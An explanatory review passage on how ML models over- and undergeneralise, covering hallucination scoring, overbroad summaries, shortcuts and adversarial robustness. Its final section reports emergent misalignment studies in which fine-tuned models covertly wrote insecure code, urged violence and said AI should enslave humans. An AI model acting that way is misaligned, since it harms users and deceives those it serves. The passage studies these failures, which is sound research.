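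Ma and colleagues' overall results mostly suggest that larger models are better at resisting their expectations, although the paper concludes that they aren't. From the smallest model to the largest, the rate fell from 52% to 30% in the InternVL3.5 family and from 63% to 37% in the Qwen2.5-VL family. The paper's conclusion holds better for some categories of question, and for InternVL3, whose two largest models both had rates of about 37%.

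Prompting helped little. Telling Qwen3-VL-8B to concentrate on the picture reduced its rate from 43% to 41%, and asking it to reason step by step raised the rate to 48%. Fine-tuning on short descriptions of rare but real situations lowered it to 35%. Another training method lowered it to 32%, but the model then gave the unusual answer to 385 questions without seeing the picture, up from 147 before. The training seems to have biased it towards some unusual answers, which would presumably cause mistakes on ordinary pictures.

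### Hallucination

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a language model for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

They argue that training would lead to such answers even if the training texts contained no mistakes. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to produce text that resembles its training data. These data contain many sentences that state someone's birthday, so the model will produce such sentences too. But birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't learnt a particular person's birthday can only guess, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

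Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens using an idea from Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds, and 20 of them were of species she saw only once. The chance that her next bird is of a species new to her is then roughly 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

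A more general result links producing false statements to failing to recognise them:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (valid statements / false statements) − δ

The misclassification rate is how often the model errs when sorting statements into valid and false, in a test where half are valid. The ratio of valid to false statements is tiny for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at one probability threshold and is usually small after pretraining. If a model can't tell real birthdays from invented ones at all, its misclassification rate is close to 1/2, so nearly all the birthdays it produces will be wrong.

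Hallucination is still avoidable. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never say anything false, but it would have a large δ because it would no longer produce text like its training data. Kalai and colleagues point out that one could easily build a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else.

Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right is worth p points on average, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

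They propose announcing a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points (the paper says two, which is a slip). A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6 points and should abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published a version of the argument in *Nature*.

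The scoring method can change which model ranks first. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) asks difficult factual questions and subtracts wrong answers from right ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. The figures marked "about" below are calculated from the published ones, assuming the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

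| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 36% | 54 |

Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct. This was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest of all. The figures in the table imply a rate of about 69% for Claude Fable 5.1, so the model that gave the most correct answers also guessed far more often when it lacked the right one. Models have still improved a lot since Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark. The best net scores were barely above zero then, and the questions have since become harder.

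Hallucination rates from different tests aren't comparable. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test from early 2026 that uses conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. Claude Opus 4.5, then the best model tested, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it. On research questions, search cut the model's rate of faulty references from 39% to 7%. Claims that the cited source didn't support were more persistent, falling from 84% to 30%.

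Let x be a question about Einstein's birthday, which the model answers correctly, and x′ the question about Kalai's, for which it makes up a date. If O is the actual date of birth, this error fits neither definition, like the change from "cat" to "fox" in the earlier example. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, so it is guessing rather than repeating an old answer.

But if O is what an honest person would say after reading the same texts as the model, the right answer to x′ is "I don't know". The model has then treated a question it can't answer like one it can, which is the same mistake as calling a bicycle edible. Kalai's prompt supports this choice of O, since it told the model to give a date only if it knew it. This choice is also more useful to developers, because they can teach a model to abstain but can't teach it every birthday.

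The model may still have some information about the difference. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that models' internal activity helps predict whether their statements are true. If a model has this information but answers anyway because its training rewarded guessing, better scoring of its answers might help more than additional facts. The answer would count as overgeneralisation whether or not the model had the information, because the definition concerns only answers.

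Other hallucinations are easier to classify. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) separates statements that contradict the user's text from those that contradict the training data or reality. In one example, a model summarises an article reporting that US regulators approved an Ebola vaccine, but writes that they rejected it. To test for overgeneralisation, one can change "approved" to "rejected" in the article and have the model summarise it again. If "rejected" appears in both summaries, the model has ignored the difference.

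The choice of O can also give strange results. *Innovation* (2026) describes an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala in which a fact is any statement that can occur in the source of the training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore count as hallucinating whenever it said something true that isn't in Wikipedia.

### Claims that are too broad

Suppose a trial finds that a diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in a group of young patients. A summary that calls the drug "effective and safe" for young people with diabetes omits the duration and the placebo comparison, and turns a result about particular patients into a claim about such patients in general. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) reports a similar summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B.

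In "Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research", Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original 200 abstracts and 100 full articles. They looked for three changes: a finding about some people becoming a claim about a whole category, a past-tense result becoming present tense, and a description becoming a recommendation. These changes aren't equally serious. Turning "was associated with" into "is associated with" may mislead nobody, while an unsupported medical recommendation could do harm.

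Three models' summaries had broad conclusions much more often than the original abstracts did. Depending on the prompt, the share with broad conclusions rose by 26 to 67 percentage points for DeepSeek, 45 to 60 for ChatGPT-4o and 56 to 73 for LLaMA 3.3 70B. Claude models did best, with changes from −1 to 20 points, where a negative figure means that fewer summaries than originals had broad conclusions, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 20 points were almost the same as ChatGPT-4.5's 21.

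The errors also went mostly in one direction. With a simple prompt, ChatGPT-4o added a broad claim to 48% of the medical abstracts and replaced a broad claim with a narrower one in only 3%. Careless summarising would presumably have narrowed claims more often.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical journal's review service. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. Broad conclusions were less than 4.85 times as common, though. If half of the experts' summaries had contained one, for example, 83% of the models' would have. The comparison included GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek but no Claude model. The experts were writing for other experts, and press officers might have drawn broad conclusions more often.

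When the prompt told models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled overall. DeepSeek drew broad conclusions more often than the originals did, and this gap grew from 26 to 67 percentage points, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap shrank from 11 points to 4. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, just as telling people not to think of something can make them think of it, but they didn't test this. Reducing the randomness of the models' output to the minimum was a more reliable remedy and lowered the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

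If O is the original text, these results fit the definition of overgeneralisation. Only 20% of the medical abstracts had a broad conclusion, but 89% of LLaMA 3.3 70B's summaries did. The model therefore drew broad conclusions from most of the cautious abstracts too, ignoring a difference that the summaries should have preserved. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't check whether the broad claims were true. Some may well be, and those would be errors only because the task was to summarise the text.

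The models in this experiment date from early 2025 or before. Two later studies included newer ones, but they asked models to judge general claims rather than write summaries. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated general scientific claims more highly than laypeople and experts did. ChatGPT-5 preferred such claims for reporting science, while the human respondents disliked them. The researchers suggest that this might explain the overly broad summaries.

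*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that models don't accept general statements indiscriminately. For example, most of the larger ones rejected "Canadians are right-handed", as people do, even though most Canadians are. Whether the twelve models accepted a statement depended most on whether they judged it to be true. This could be a problem for summaries, because a broad claim may be true, or seem true, even when the study being summarised doesn't support it.

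### From groups to individuals

A model can also go wrong when it applies a general claim to a particular case. One example from Ilievski and colleagues is predicting a person's traits from group statistics, which resembles human stereotyping. But such predictions aren't always mistakes.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on this kind of inference. If birds fly and Tweety is a bird, it is reasonable to conclude that Tweety flies, but the conclusion no longer follows if Tweety turns out to be a penguin. If a model's answer is still that Tweety flies, it has overgeneralised. Several leading models did well on many of the problems, but most of the 28 either treated "birds fly" as meaning that *all* birds fly or failed to distinguish reasonable assumptions from strict logical deductions. As in Ma and colleagues' tests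 with pictures, asking for step-by-step reasoning often made the results worse.

The same applies to predictions about people. Suppose 70% of the borrowers in a town repay their loans on time. If a bank knows nothing else about an applicant from that town, a 70% chance of repayment is a good estimate. But suppose the application also shows ten years without a missed payment, and 97% of people with such a record repay on time, wherever they live. A model that still estimates 70% is overgeneralising, because it ignores the applicant's payment record.

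If the model must answer "yes" or "no" and is given only the town, it will answer "yes" for everyone and be wrong about 30% of them. These errors are overgeneralisation by the definition if O is what the borrowers actually do. But the model receives the same input for all of them, so it couldn't tell them apart however well it was trained. The remedy is to collect more information or let the model answer with a probability.

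When someone belongs to several groups and the generalisations about those groups conflict, even a tentative conclusion can be unreasonable. One of Kirkpatrick and Sterken's problems says that Quakers are pacifists, that Republicans are not, and that Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Nothing follows about whether Nixon was a pacifist, so a model that concludes either way has ignored one of the two groups.

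Some tasks rule out group statistics even when they would improve predictions. Suppose a school system uses a model to mark essays and requires marks to depend only on the essay. The model has learnt that pupils from a certain school usually get low marks, so it gives all their essays a low mark. It overgeneralises when it gives a brilliant essay from that school the same mark as a poor one. If the brilliant essay would have got a high mark under another school's name, the model also undergeneralises.

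## How the two errors are related

The essay-marking model makes both errors because its marks depend on the school as well as the essay. The two errors often share a cause, so they are less like opposites than their names suggest. Their names resemble the older terms overfitting and underfitting, which mean something else.

### Overfitting, underfitting and memorisation

A model overfits when it picks up accidental details of its training cases and so does much better on them than on new cases. It underfits when it is too simple to do well even on the training cases. Engineers diagnose both by comparing average errors, whereas undergeneralisation and overgeneralisation describe how a model's answer changes between two particular inputs.

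Suppose the edible mushrooms in an app's training data have caps narrower than 8 cm, except for one 11 cm specimen, and the poisonous ones have caps wider than 8 cm. An overfitted model might label every mushroom with a cap between 10.9 and 11.1 cm edible, including a new poisonous one of 11 cm. Like the misread "3" in the first section, this mistake can count as either error. It is undergeneralisation in that the model fails to treat the new mushroom like a poisonous 10 cm one that it gets right, and overgeneralisation in that it treats the new mushroom like the edible specimen.

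An underfitted model might answer "edible" every time because most of its training mushrooms were edible. It would then overgeneralise by calling every poisonous mushroom edible. A slightly less crude model that used only colour could make both errors.

Memorisation means storing particular training cases, and it isn't always a fault. A model may as well memorise that Paris is the capital of France, to use an example from Ilievski and colleagues. Memorising that Joe Biden is president of the United States is riskier, because a model that still names him after he has left office overgeneralises. A model that has memorised a fact in only one direction, as in the reversal curse, undergeneralises. Memorisation can also hide errors from testers. Ilievski and colleagues cite a finding that ChatGPT did surprisingly well on benchmarks published before its release and much worse on later ones. They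 attribute the difference to test material in its training data.

### Shortcuts

A **shortcut** is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. A common example is a cow detector trained on photographs that nearly always show cows on grass and other things elsewhere. Suppose the detector learns to respond only to grass.

| Photograph | Reference, O | Detector, f | Result |
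|---|---|---|---|
| Cow in a meadow (x) | cow | cow | correct |
| Cow on a beach | cow | no cow | undergeneralisation |
| Empty meadow | no cow | cow | overgeneralisation |

Whether we call the error undergeneralisation or overgeneralisation depends on which feature we describe. The same rule makes the detector too sensitive to the background and not sensitive enough to the animal, so it makes little sense to ask whether the detector generalises too much or too little overall.

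Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, measured both errors in models that answer questions about pictures. For each object, they had GPT-4 list things that often appear near it, sorted photographs by whether those things were present, and asked the models whether they could see the object. Llama 3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but only 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. Among pictures without a hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in other scenes. Qwen3.5, a model from 2026, showed a similar pattern across a range of everyday objects. Its recognition rate fell from 96.9% to 86.4% when an object's usual surroundings were missing. In pictures without the object, its rate of false reports rose from 0.3% to 6.8% when those surroundings were present.

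These averages are close to worst cases, because the researchers chose the most misleading cue for each object. The pictures with and without the cue were also different photographs, and a hydrant in a warehouse may be harder to recognise for reasons other than the missing cue. Another test used the same photographs and removed only the object from the model's input. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35% of the pictures with the strongest cue and 15% of those without it. Pictures with a piece missing are unusual, which may have raised both figures.

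Prompts mostly reduced one error while increasing the other. When Hosseini and colleagues told the model LLaVA to focus on key details and avoid misleading backgrounds, it recognised 91% of objects shown without their usual cue, up from 85%. But its rate of false reports when a cue was present rose from 12.5% to 24.6%. Asking it to describe the picture first cut false reports to 5.6%, but also cut recognition to 72%. Both prompts seem to have changed how readily the model answers "yes" without changing what it relies on.

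Models often learn shortcuts because simple features are enough to fit the training data, a tendency known as simplicity bias. In Ilievski and colleagues' example, a model learns to distinguish oranges from avocados by colour alone, although other features would work equally well. The usual penalty in training, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the right label. If colour alone raises p to 99.9%, the penalty falls to about 0.001, so learning shape or texture too can reduce it by at most that amount. The model may then label an unripe green orange as an avocado.

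### How much a classifier ignores

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) examined what an accurate image classifier ignores. They looked for changes that replace the object in the picture without changing the model's output, whereas earlier research on adversarial examples had mostly looked for tiny changes that alter the model's answer.

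An ordinary network discards information as it computes its answer, which makes it hard to see which information it didn't use. Researchers therefore built a network that discards nothing and can run backwards. Its classifier uses only 1,000 of the network's final values, one for each class in ImageNet. They combined those 1,000 values from one photograph with the unused values from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first.

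The network's unusual design doesn't seem to be responsible. The network was about as accurate as a standard one of the time, and a search method produced similar pictures for an ordinary network, ResNet-152. Any network that reduces a photograph to 1,000 numbers must give many pictures the same output, but surprisingly, these include fairly natural pictures of quite different things.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss, which doesn't reward a network for using every relevant feature once a few are sufficient. As a remedy, they train a second classifier to predict the label from the values the network doesn't use for its answer, and penalise the network when that classifier succeeds. They proved that, if this training succeeds fully, the values the network does use keep all the available information about the label, even after certain kinds of distribution shift.

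### Robustness within a radius

The pictures in that experiment could differ from the original by any amount. Tramèr and colleagues studied small changes and distinguished two kinds of adversarial example. *Sensitivity-based* examples make a model undergeneralise, and *invariance-based* examples make it overgeneralise.

The main defence against sensitivity-based examples is adversarial training. For each training image x with label y, an algorithm searches the images within a distance ε of x for the one on which the model does worst, and the model then trains on that image with the old label y. The quantity to minimise is the average of

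max L(f(x + δ), y), over all changes δ of size at most ε

This gives every image within the radius the same label as x. In effect, it replaces O near each training image with the rule that small changes don't change the label.

Whether that rule is right depends on how one measures size. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance measure *aligned* with O if every input of the same class as x is closer to x than every input of a different class. Distances computed from pixel values are not aligned. In a 784-pixel image of a handwritten 3, each pixel's brightness ranges from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Lightening 600 black background pixels to 0.2 leaves the digit easy to read but moves the image a Euclidean distance of 0.2 × √600, or about 4.9. Tramèr and colleagues show a 3 that turns into a 5 when only 20 pixels change, a distance of at most √20, or about 4.5.

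No radius deals with both changes. Suppose the model reads the original 3 correctly.

- If it is robust up to a distance of 4, it may still misread the 3 on a grey background, because the guarantee doesn't extend that far.
- If it is robust up to 5, it reads the grey version correctly but must also call the 5 a "3".
- If it is robust up to 4.7, it must call the 5 a "3" and may still misread the grey version.

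The same argument applies in general. Let ε\*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different label. A model that keeps its answer for all changes up to some ε above ε\*(x) will certainly overgeneralise. If ε is no larger than ε\*(x), the model might undergeneralise, because under a misaligned distance some harmless changes are bigger than ε\*(x).

A better distance measure would help, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing an aligned one is as hard as solving the classification task. With an aligned distance, one labelled example of each class is enough to classify every input perfectly, because the example nearest to an input always has the right label. Ten labelled digits, one of each, would be enough to classify all others. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can define an aligned distance as 0 between inputs with the same label and 1 between inputs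 with different labels. The proof covers only measures that are right for every input, so it doesn't rule out imperfect measures that are better than pixel distance.

### The digit experiment

Tramèr and colleagues tested their argument on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They concede that MNIST can be a poor choice for studying adversarial examples. But they could only observe the side effects of strong robustness in models that had it, and MNIST was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained models to withstand fairly large changes.

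The researchers altered digits automatically by finding a similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and moving the original towards it as far as the limit allowed. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand. They then showed the results to 40 people. When no pixel could change by more than 0.4, at least 70% of these people agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatic alterations and 88% of the manual ones.

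They gave these images to a model with a certificate, a mathematical proof that its accuracy on the test digits stays at 87% or more under any change within the 0.4 limit. The proof is correct, but only for accuracy measured against the original labels. The model matched the human labellers' answers on 60% of the automatically altered digits (63% elsewhere in the paper) and 12% of those altered by hand, where guessing would give 10%.

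A model that never changed its answer would score almost the same, because people did not agree on a new digit for 63% of the automatically altered images and 12% of the manually altered ones. The gap between 60% and 12% therefore mostly reflects how often the alterations changed the digit people saw. The model hardly responded to the alterations, and gave the original label to 96% of the automatically altered digits.

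An undefended model had the opposite weakness. It got no sensitivity-based examples right, but it agreed with people on 51% of the digits that the automatic method had successfully changed within the 0.4 limit. Five defended models agreed with people on 8% to 27% of them. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a single design with larger and larger radii, it became more vulnerable to invariance-based examples, and even a radius below 0.1 did some harm. The argument about distance doesn't explain the harm at such a small radius, because changes that small presumably rarely turn one digit into another.

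Their further explanation is that models can learn a kind of shortcut. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels helps predict whether a digit is an 8, although it presumably has little to do with being an 8 in general. Small changes to an image barely affect this number, so a model can use it to be both accurate on MNIST and very robust. Similarly, adversarial training might encourage a cow detector to rely on grass, because painting over a meadow takes more pixels than painting over a cow.

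### Tests on photographs

Later studies found related problems in photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues tested models on CIFAR-10 images in which each pixel could change by at most 8/255, the standard limit and about 3% of the brightness range. Their best model got 2,629 of 10,000 altered images wrong. Using labels from three team members and GPT-4, the researchers judged that 727 of these images no longer fitted their original labels. For 39% of the 727, the model chose the same label as most of the human labellers, but the benchmark counted its answer as an error.

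Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score only about 90% on the whole test. They used just three labellers, all from their own team, who misread some pictures before any alteration. Still, the result suggests that even this small radius includes changes that matter.

Yeats, Darwin and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?*, used an image generator to make small edits meant to change a picture's class. Adversarially trained models often still gave the edited picture its old label. This is weaker evidence than the digit experiment, because the new labels came from the generator. The researchers checked those labels with ordinary classifiers, which also react to meaningless changes.

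However, adversarial training does more than make models less responsive. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people altered photographs for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. Alterations designed to mislead an ordinary network had little effect on people, but alterations within the same limit designed to mislead an adversarially trained network led them to abandon the original category about 90% of the time. The limit was a distance of 30 across 150,528 pixel values, or a typical change of 0.08 per value on a scale from 0 to 1.

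After adversarial training, the networks were affected by changes that also affected people, though people still needed changes about twice as large for the same effect. The training had therefore brought the networks' sensitivity closer to people's, which would be hard to explain if it only taught the networks to ignore changes.

### Whether curing one error must worsen the other

Tramèr and colleagues prove that if a model must keep its answer for every change up to a fixed size, and the measure of size is misaligned with O, then no choice of size rules out both errors. A precursor of their paper, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues' *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), points out that the two errors can vary independently, so a cure for one doesn't always worsen the other. Suppose a mushroom app computes a score that gives a large weight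 to gloss, which is irrelevant, and no weight to gill colour, which is relevant. Its developers can lower the weight on gloss or raise the weight on gill colour without changing the other weight.

Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, works somewhat like this if the developers know that the alterations are harmless. Tramèr and colleagues argue that it may reduce both errors. When they slightly rotated and shifted digits during adversarial training, the models agreed with people more often on invariance-based examples. But models trained for large radii still did worse than the undefended model, and the researchers don't consider augmentation sufficient yet.

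In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), Rauter, Nocker and colleagues tried a more direct remedy by adding 500 invariance-based examples to the training data, with labels chosen by ten people. The table gives the accuracy of their digit classifier on each kind of example.

| Training | Sensitivity-based | Invariance-based |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 80% |
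| With sensitivity-based examples | 89% | 58% |
| With both kinds at once | 79% | 71% |

Compared with training on sensitivity-based examples alone, training on both kinds raised the score on one test by 13 points and lowered it on the other by 10. This trade-off is much milder than the one between the first two rows. The figures are rough, because each test had only 100 images.

*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to reduce one error without worsening the other in graph networks. These models classify items partly by their links, as one might classify research papers by their citations. The researchers generated artificial graphs by a known recipe, so they could calculate an item's most likely class after any change to its links, and they used this calculation as O. Every model they tested sometimes kept its answer after the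 most likely class had changed. Giving the models the known labels of other items greatly reduced this error and tended to improve accuracy and resistance to harmless changes. The researchers also proved that, for a newly added item, a model can be as accurate as possible and free of both errors when O determines which changes matter.

*Training Image Derivatives* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion. A function's gradient is the direction in which its value rises fastest. If f and O have different gradients at some input, there is generally a small step that changes the value of one but not the other. If the gradients are equal, no such step exists and there is no trade-off. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, likewise suggest that the known conflict between robustness and accuracy may come from defining robustness as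 an answer that stays constant for nearby inputs. They would instead have the model's output change as the right answer does.

All of these approaches need information about O that the size of a change doesn't provide. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) divides the changes within a radius into those that preserve O's label and those that alter it, and only O can determine which changes belong in each group. Shrinking the radius doesn't remove this need. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) proves that, for any way of sorting all n-by-n images into classes, small changes can move almost every image in all but one class out of its class. The change needed is at most a fixed multiple of √n in Euclidean distance, while a black image and a white one are n apart. People sort images too, so the theorem applies to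 a human O as well as to f, although some of these changes may only produce pictures that nobody could label.

Rauter and colleagues also retrained an ordinary model on invariance-based examples without human labels. They gave each altered digit the label of the image it came from, as if the alteration didn't matter. The model's accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%, but only to 95% when people chose the labels.

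## When trained behaviour spreads too far or not far enough

Developers train language models to behave in certain ways, such as helping users and refusing dangerous requests, as well as to give correct answers. Training can cover only a sample of the situations a model will meet, so the behaviour has to generalise too. This behaviour is a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way, and the natural reference for judging how it generalises is what the trainers intended. The UK government's AI Security Institute also uses this reference. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines alignment as "whether an AI model reliably acts as intended". Some developers write their intentions down. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans*, says that Claude should "basically never directly lie or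 actively deceive".

The earlier definitions still work if f(x) is what the model does in situation x and O(x) is what its trainers intended it to do there. But behaviour is harder to compare than labels. Two answers of "edible" are the same, while sabotaged code and bad medical advice may have no words in common. They count as the same behaviour only under a description such as "harming the user without warning", and under another description they may count as different.

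### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case of a disposition that spreads too far is **emergent misalignment**, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant replied with code that contained a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. In one example, the user asked for a function that copies a file, and the assistant's code also gave everyone on the computer full access to the copy.

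The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new coding tasks, which the original model rarely did. The researchers then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o scored each answer for harm and coherence so the researchers could leave out the incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. Some answers recommended violence to users who had asked something harmless, and others asserted that AI should enslave humans. With GPT-4.1, a newer model, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%.

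Three control groups help to narrow down the cause. In their first report of the effect, from February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned one group of models on secure code and another on examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. They trained the third on the same insecure code as the original models, but in these examples the user had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a security class. None of the three groups became broadly misaligned. The researchers averaged over ten training runs on the original data and six for each control, so a few unlucky runs don't explain the difference.

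The group with the classroom request is the most informative because its code was identical. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the code. The models trained to comply with harmful requests did what harmful users asked, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused those users but gave harmful answers to people who had made harmless requests.

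The researchers wanted insecure code in reply to coding requests and ordinary help in reply to everything else. If x is a coding request and x′ is a message from a bored user, O(x′) differs from O(x), but the model harms the user in both cases. This is overgeneralisation if the conduct is described as harming the user, but not if it is described as writing insecure code, because the model stopped doing that when the subject changed.

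### Training data that look harmless

Fine-tuning can cause misalignment even when each training example is harmless on its own. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4o on the numbers, without the instruction. The numbers often included ones with bad associations, such as 666. This copy became misaligned too, mostly when the questions had the same layout as the training data. Models trained on numbers from an ordinary or a helpful GPT-4o showed almost no misalignment.

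*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists other cases. In one, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) used facts that are individually innocuous but together imply a persona. Suppose a model learns to answer that it lives in Baker Street, plays the violin and has a friend who is a doctor. Each answer is unremarkable, but together they suggest Sherlock Holmes. If the model then answered questions about medicine or politics like a Victorian detective, it would have generalised from the facts to the person. Other researchers produced misalignment by fine-tuning models on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

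A developer who checks fine-tuning data for harmful examples could therefore miss the problem, which may lie in a pattern that no single example contains.

### Why it spreads

Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the model takes on a persona. Language models learn from text by many authors, and predicting how a text continues is easier if the model can tell what sort of person is writing. A model that has learnt to represent malicious authors can learn to write insecure code by becoming more like one, which then affects its other answers. Betley and colleagues cite several studies that support this. In one, OpenAI researchers found a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of internal activity that training on insecure code strengthens and that then appears when the model answers questions unrelated to code. Other researchers have reduced misalignment by subtracting similar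 patterns from the model's activity.

Models may also overgeneralise because the broad behaviour is simpler. "Harm the user" fits the training data just as well as "harm the user if the request is about code", without needing a condition. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that the broad solution is more stable than the narrow one and easier for training to reach. This resembles the simplicity bias that leads classifiers to learn shortcuts.

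In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) instead blame training that continues for too long. They saved copies of each model during fine-tuning and tested how well each copy had learnt to write insecure code and how it completed 240 neutral sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learnt 93% of the coding task after 8 of 40 steps and showed no significant misalignment, but it became much more misaligned soon afterwards. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learnt about the task.

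Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would help, because in their tests a model kept improving at the task after misalignment had appeared. They used a smaller model, which may explain some of the disagreement. Schreiber and Goldstein also had only 720 completions from each copy, so "no significant misalignment" doesn't rule out a small increase.

Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment generally rose as the training loss fell. They tried several training schedules on risky financial advice, and none gave much better behaviour at the same loss. This is compatible with early stopping, which may just mean stopping at a higher loss. A model that already writes insecure code nearly every time can still lower its loss by reproducing the exact training replies more closely.

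A further proposal is that misalignment spreads to whatever resembles the training data, as measured inside the model. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the long list of numbers that a model computes when it processes a prompt. They averaged these lists over the training prompts to get a centre c, and defined the distance of a new prompt with list a as

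distance = 1 − cos(a, c)

This is 0 if a and c point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Li and colleagues measured the distances before any fine-tuning, then had GPT-5.4 score the fine-tuned models' replies to 822 prompts from real users on a scale of evil from 0 to 100. Prompts closer to the training data got more evil replies, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. (A value of −1 would mean that the closer prompt always got the more evil reply.) An individual reply is probably harder to predict than this suggests, because they averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at similar distances and chose the part of each network where the correlation was strongest.

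They also changed the format of the training data but not the content, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code. Misalignment fell by about half on average. Similarly, Betley and colleagues had found that the insecure-code models gave worse answers when the questions were asked in a code template.

Li and colleagues think these results refute the persona explanation. When they only instructed ordinary models to be evil, distance from the training data no longer predicted the replies, with an average correlation of −0.08. But the correlation differed widely between the four models. It was +0.69 for Gemma-3 and −0.66 for Olmo-3.1, which is almost the same as Olmo-3.1's correlation after fine-tuning, −0.65.

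In another, more convincing experiment, they took a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice and removed the pattern of activity associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. If the same evil persona caused the misalignment in both models, this should have reduced it. Instead, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%, although removing the medical model's own pattern lowered it to 1.3%. This counts against a single evil persona, but there could be several. Domingues and colleagues mention an observation that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on wrong advice recommend harmful things directly.

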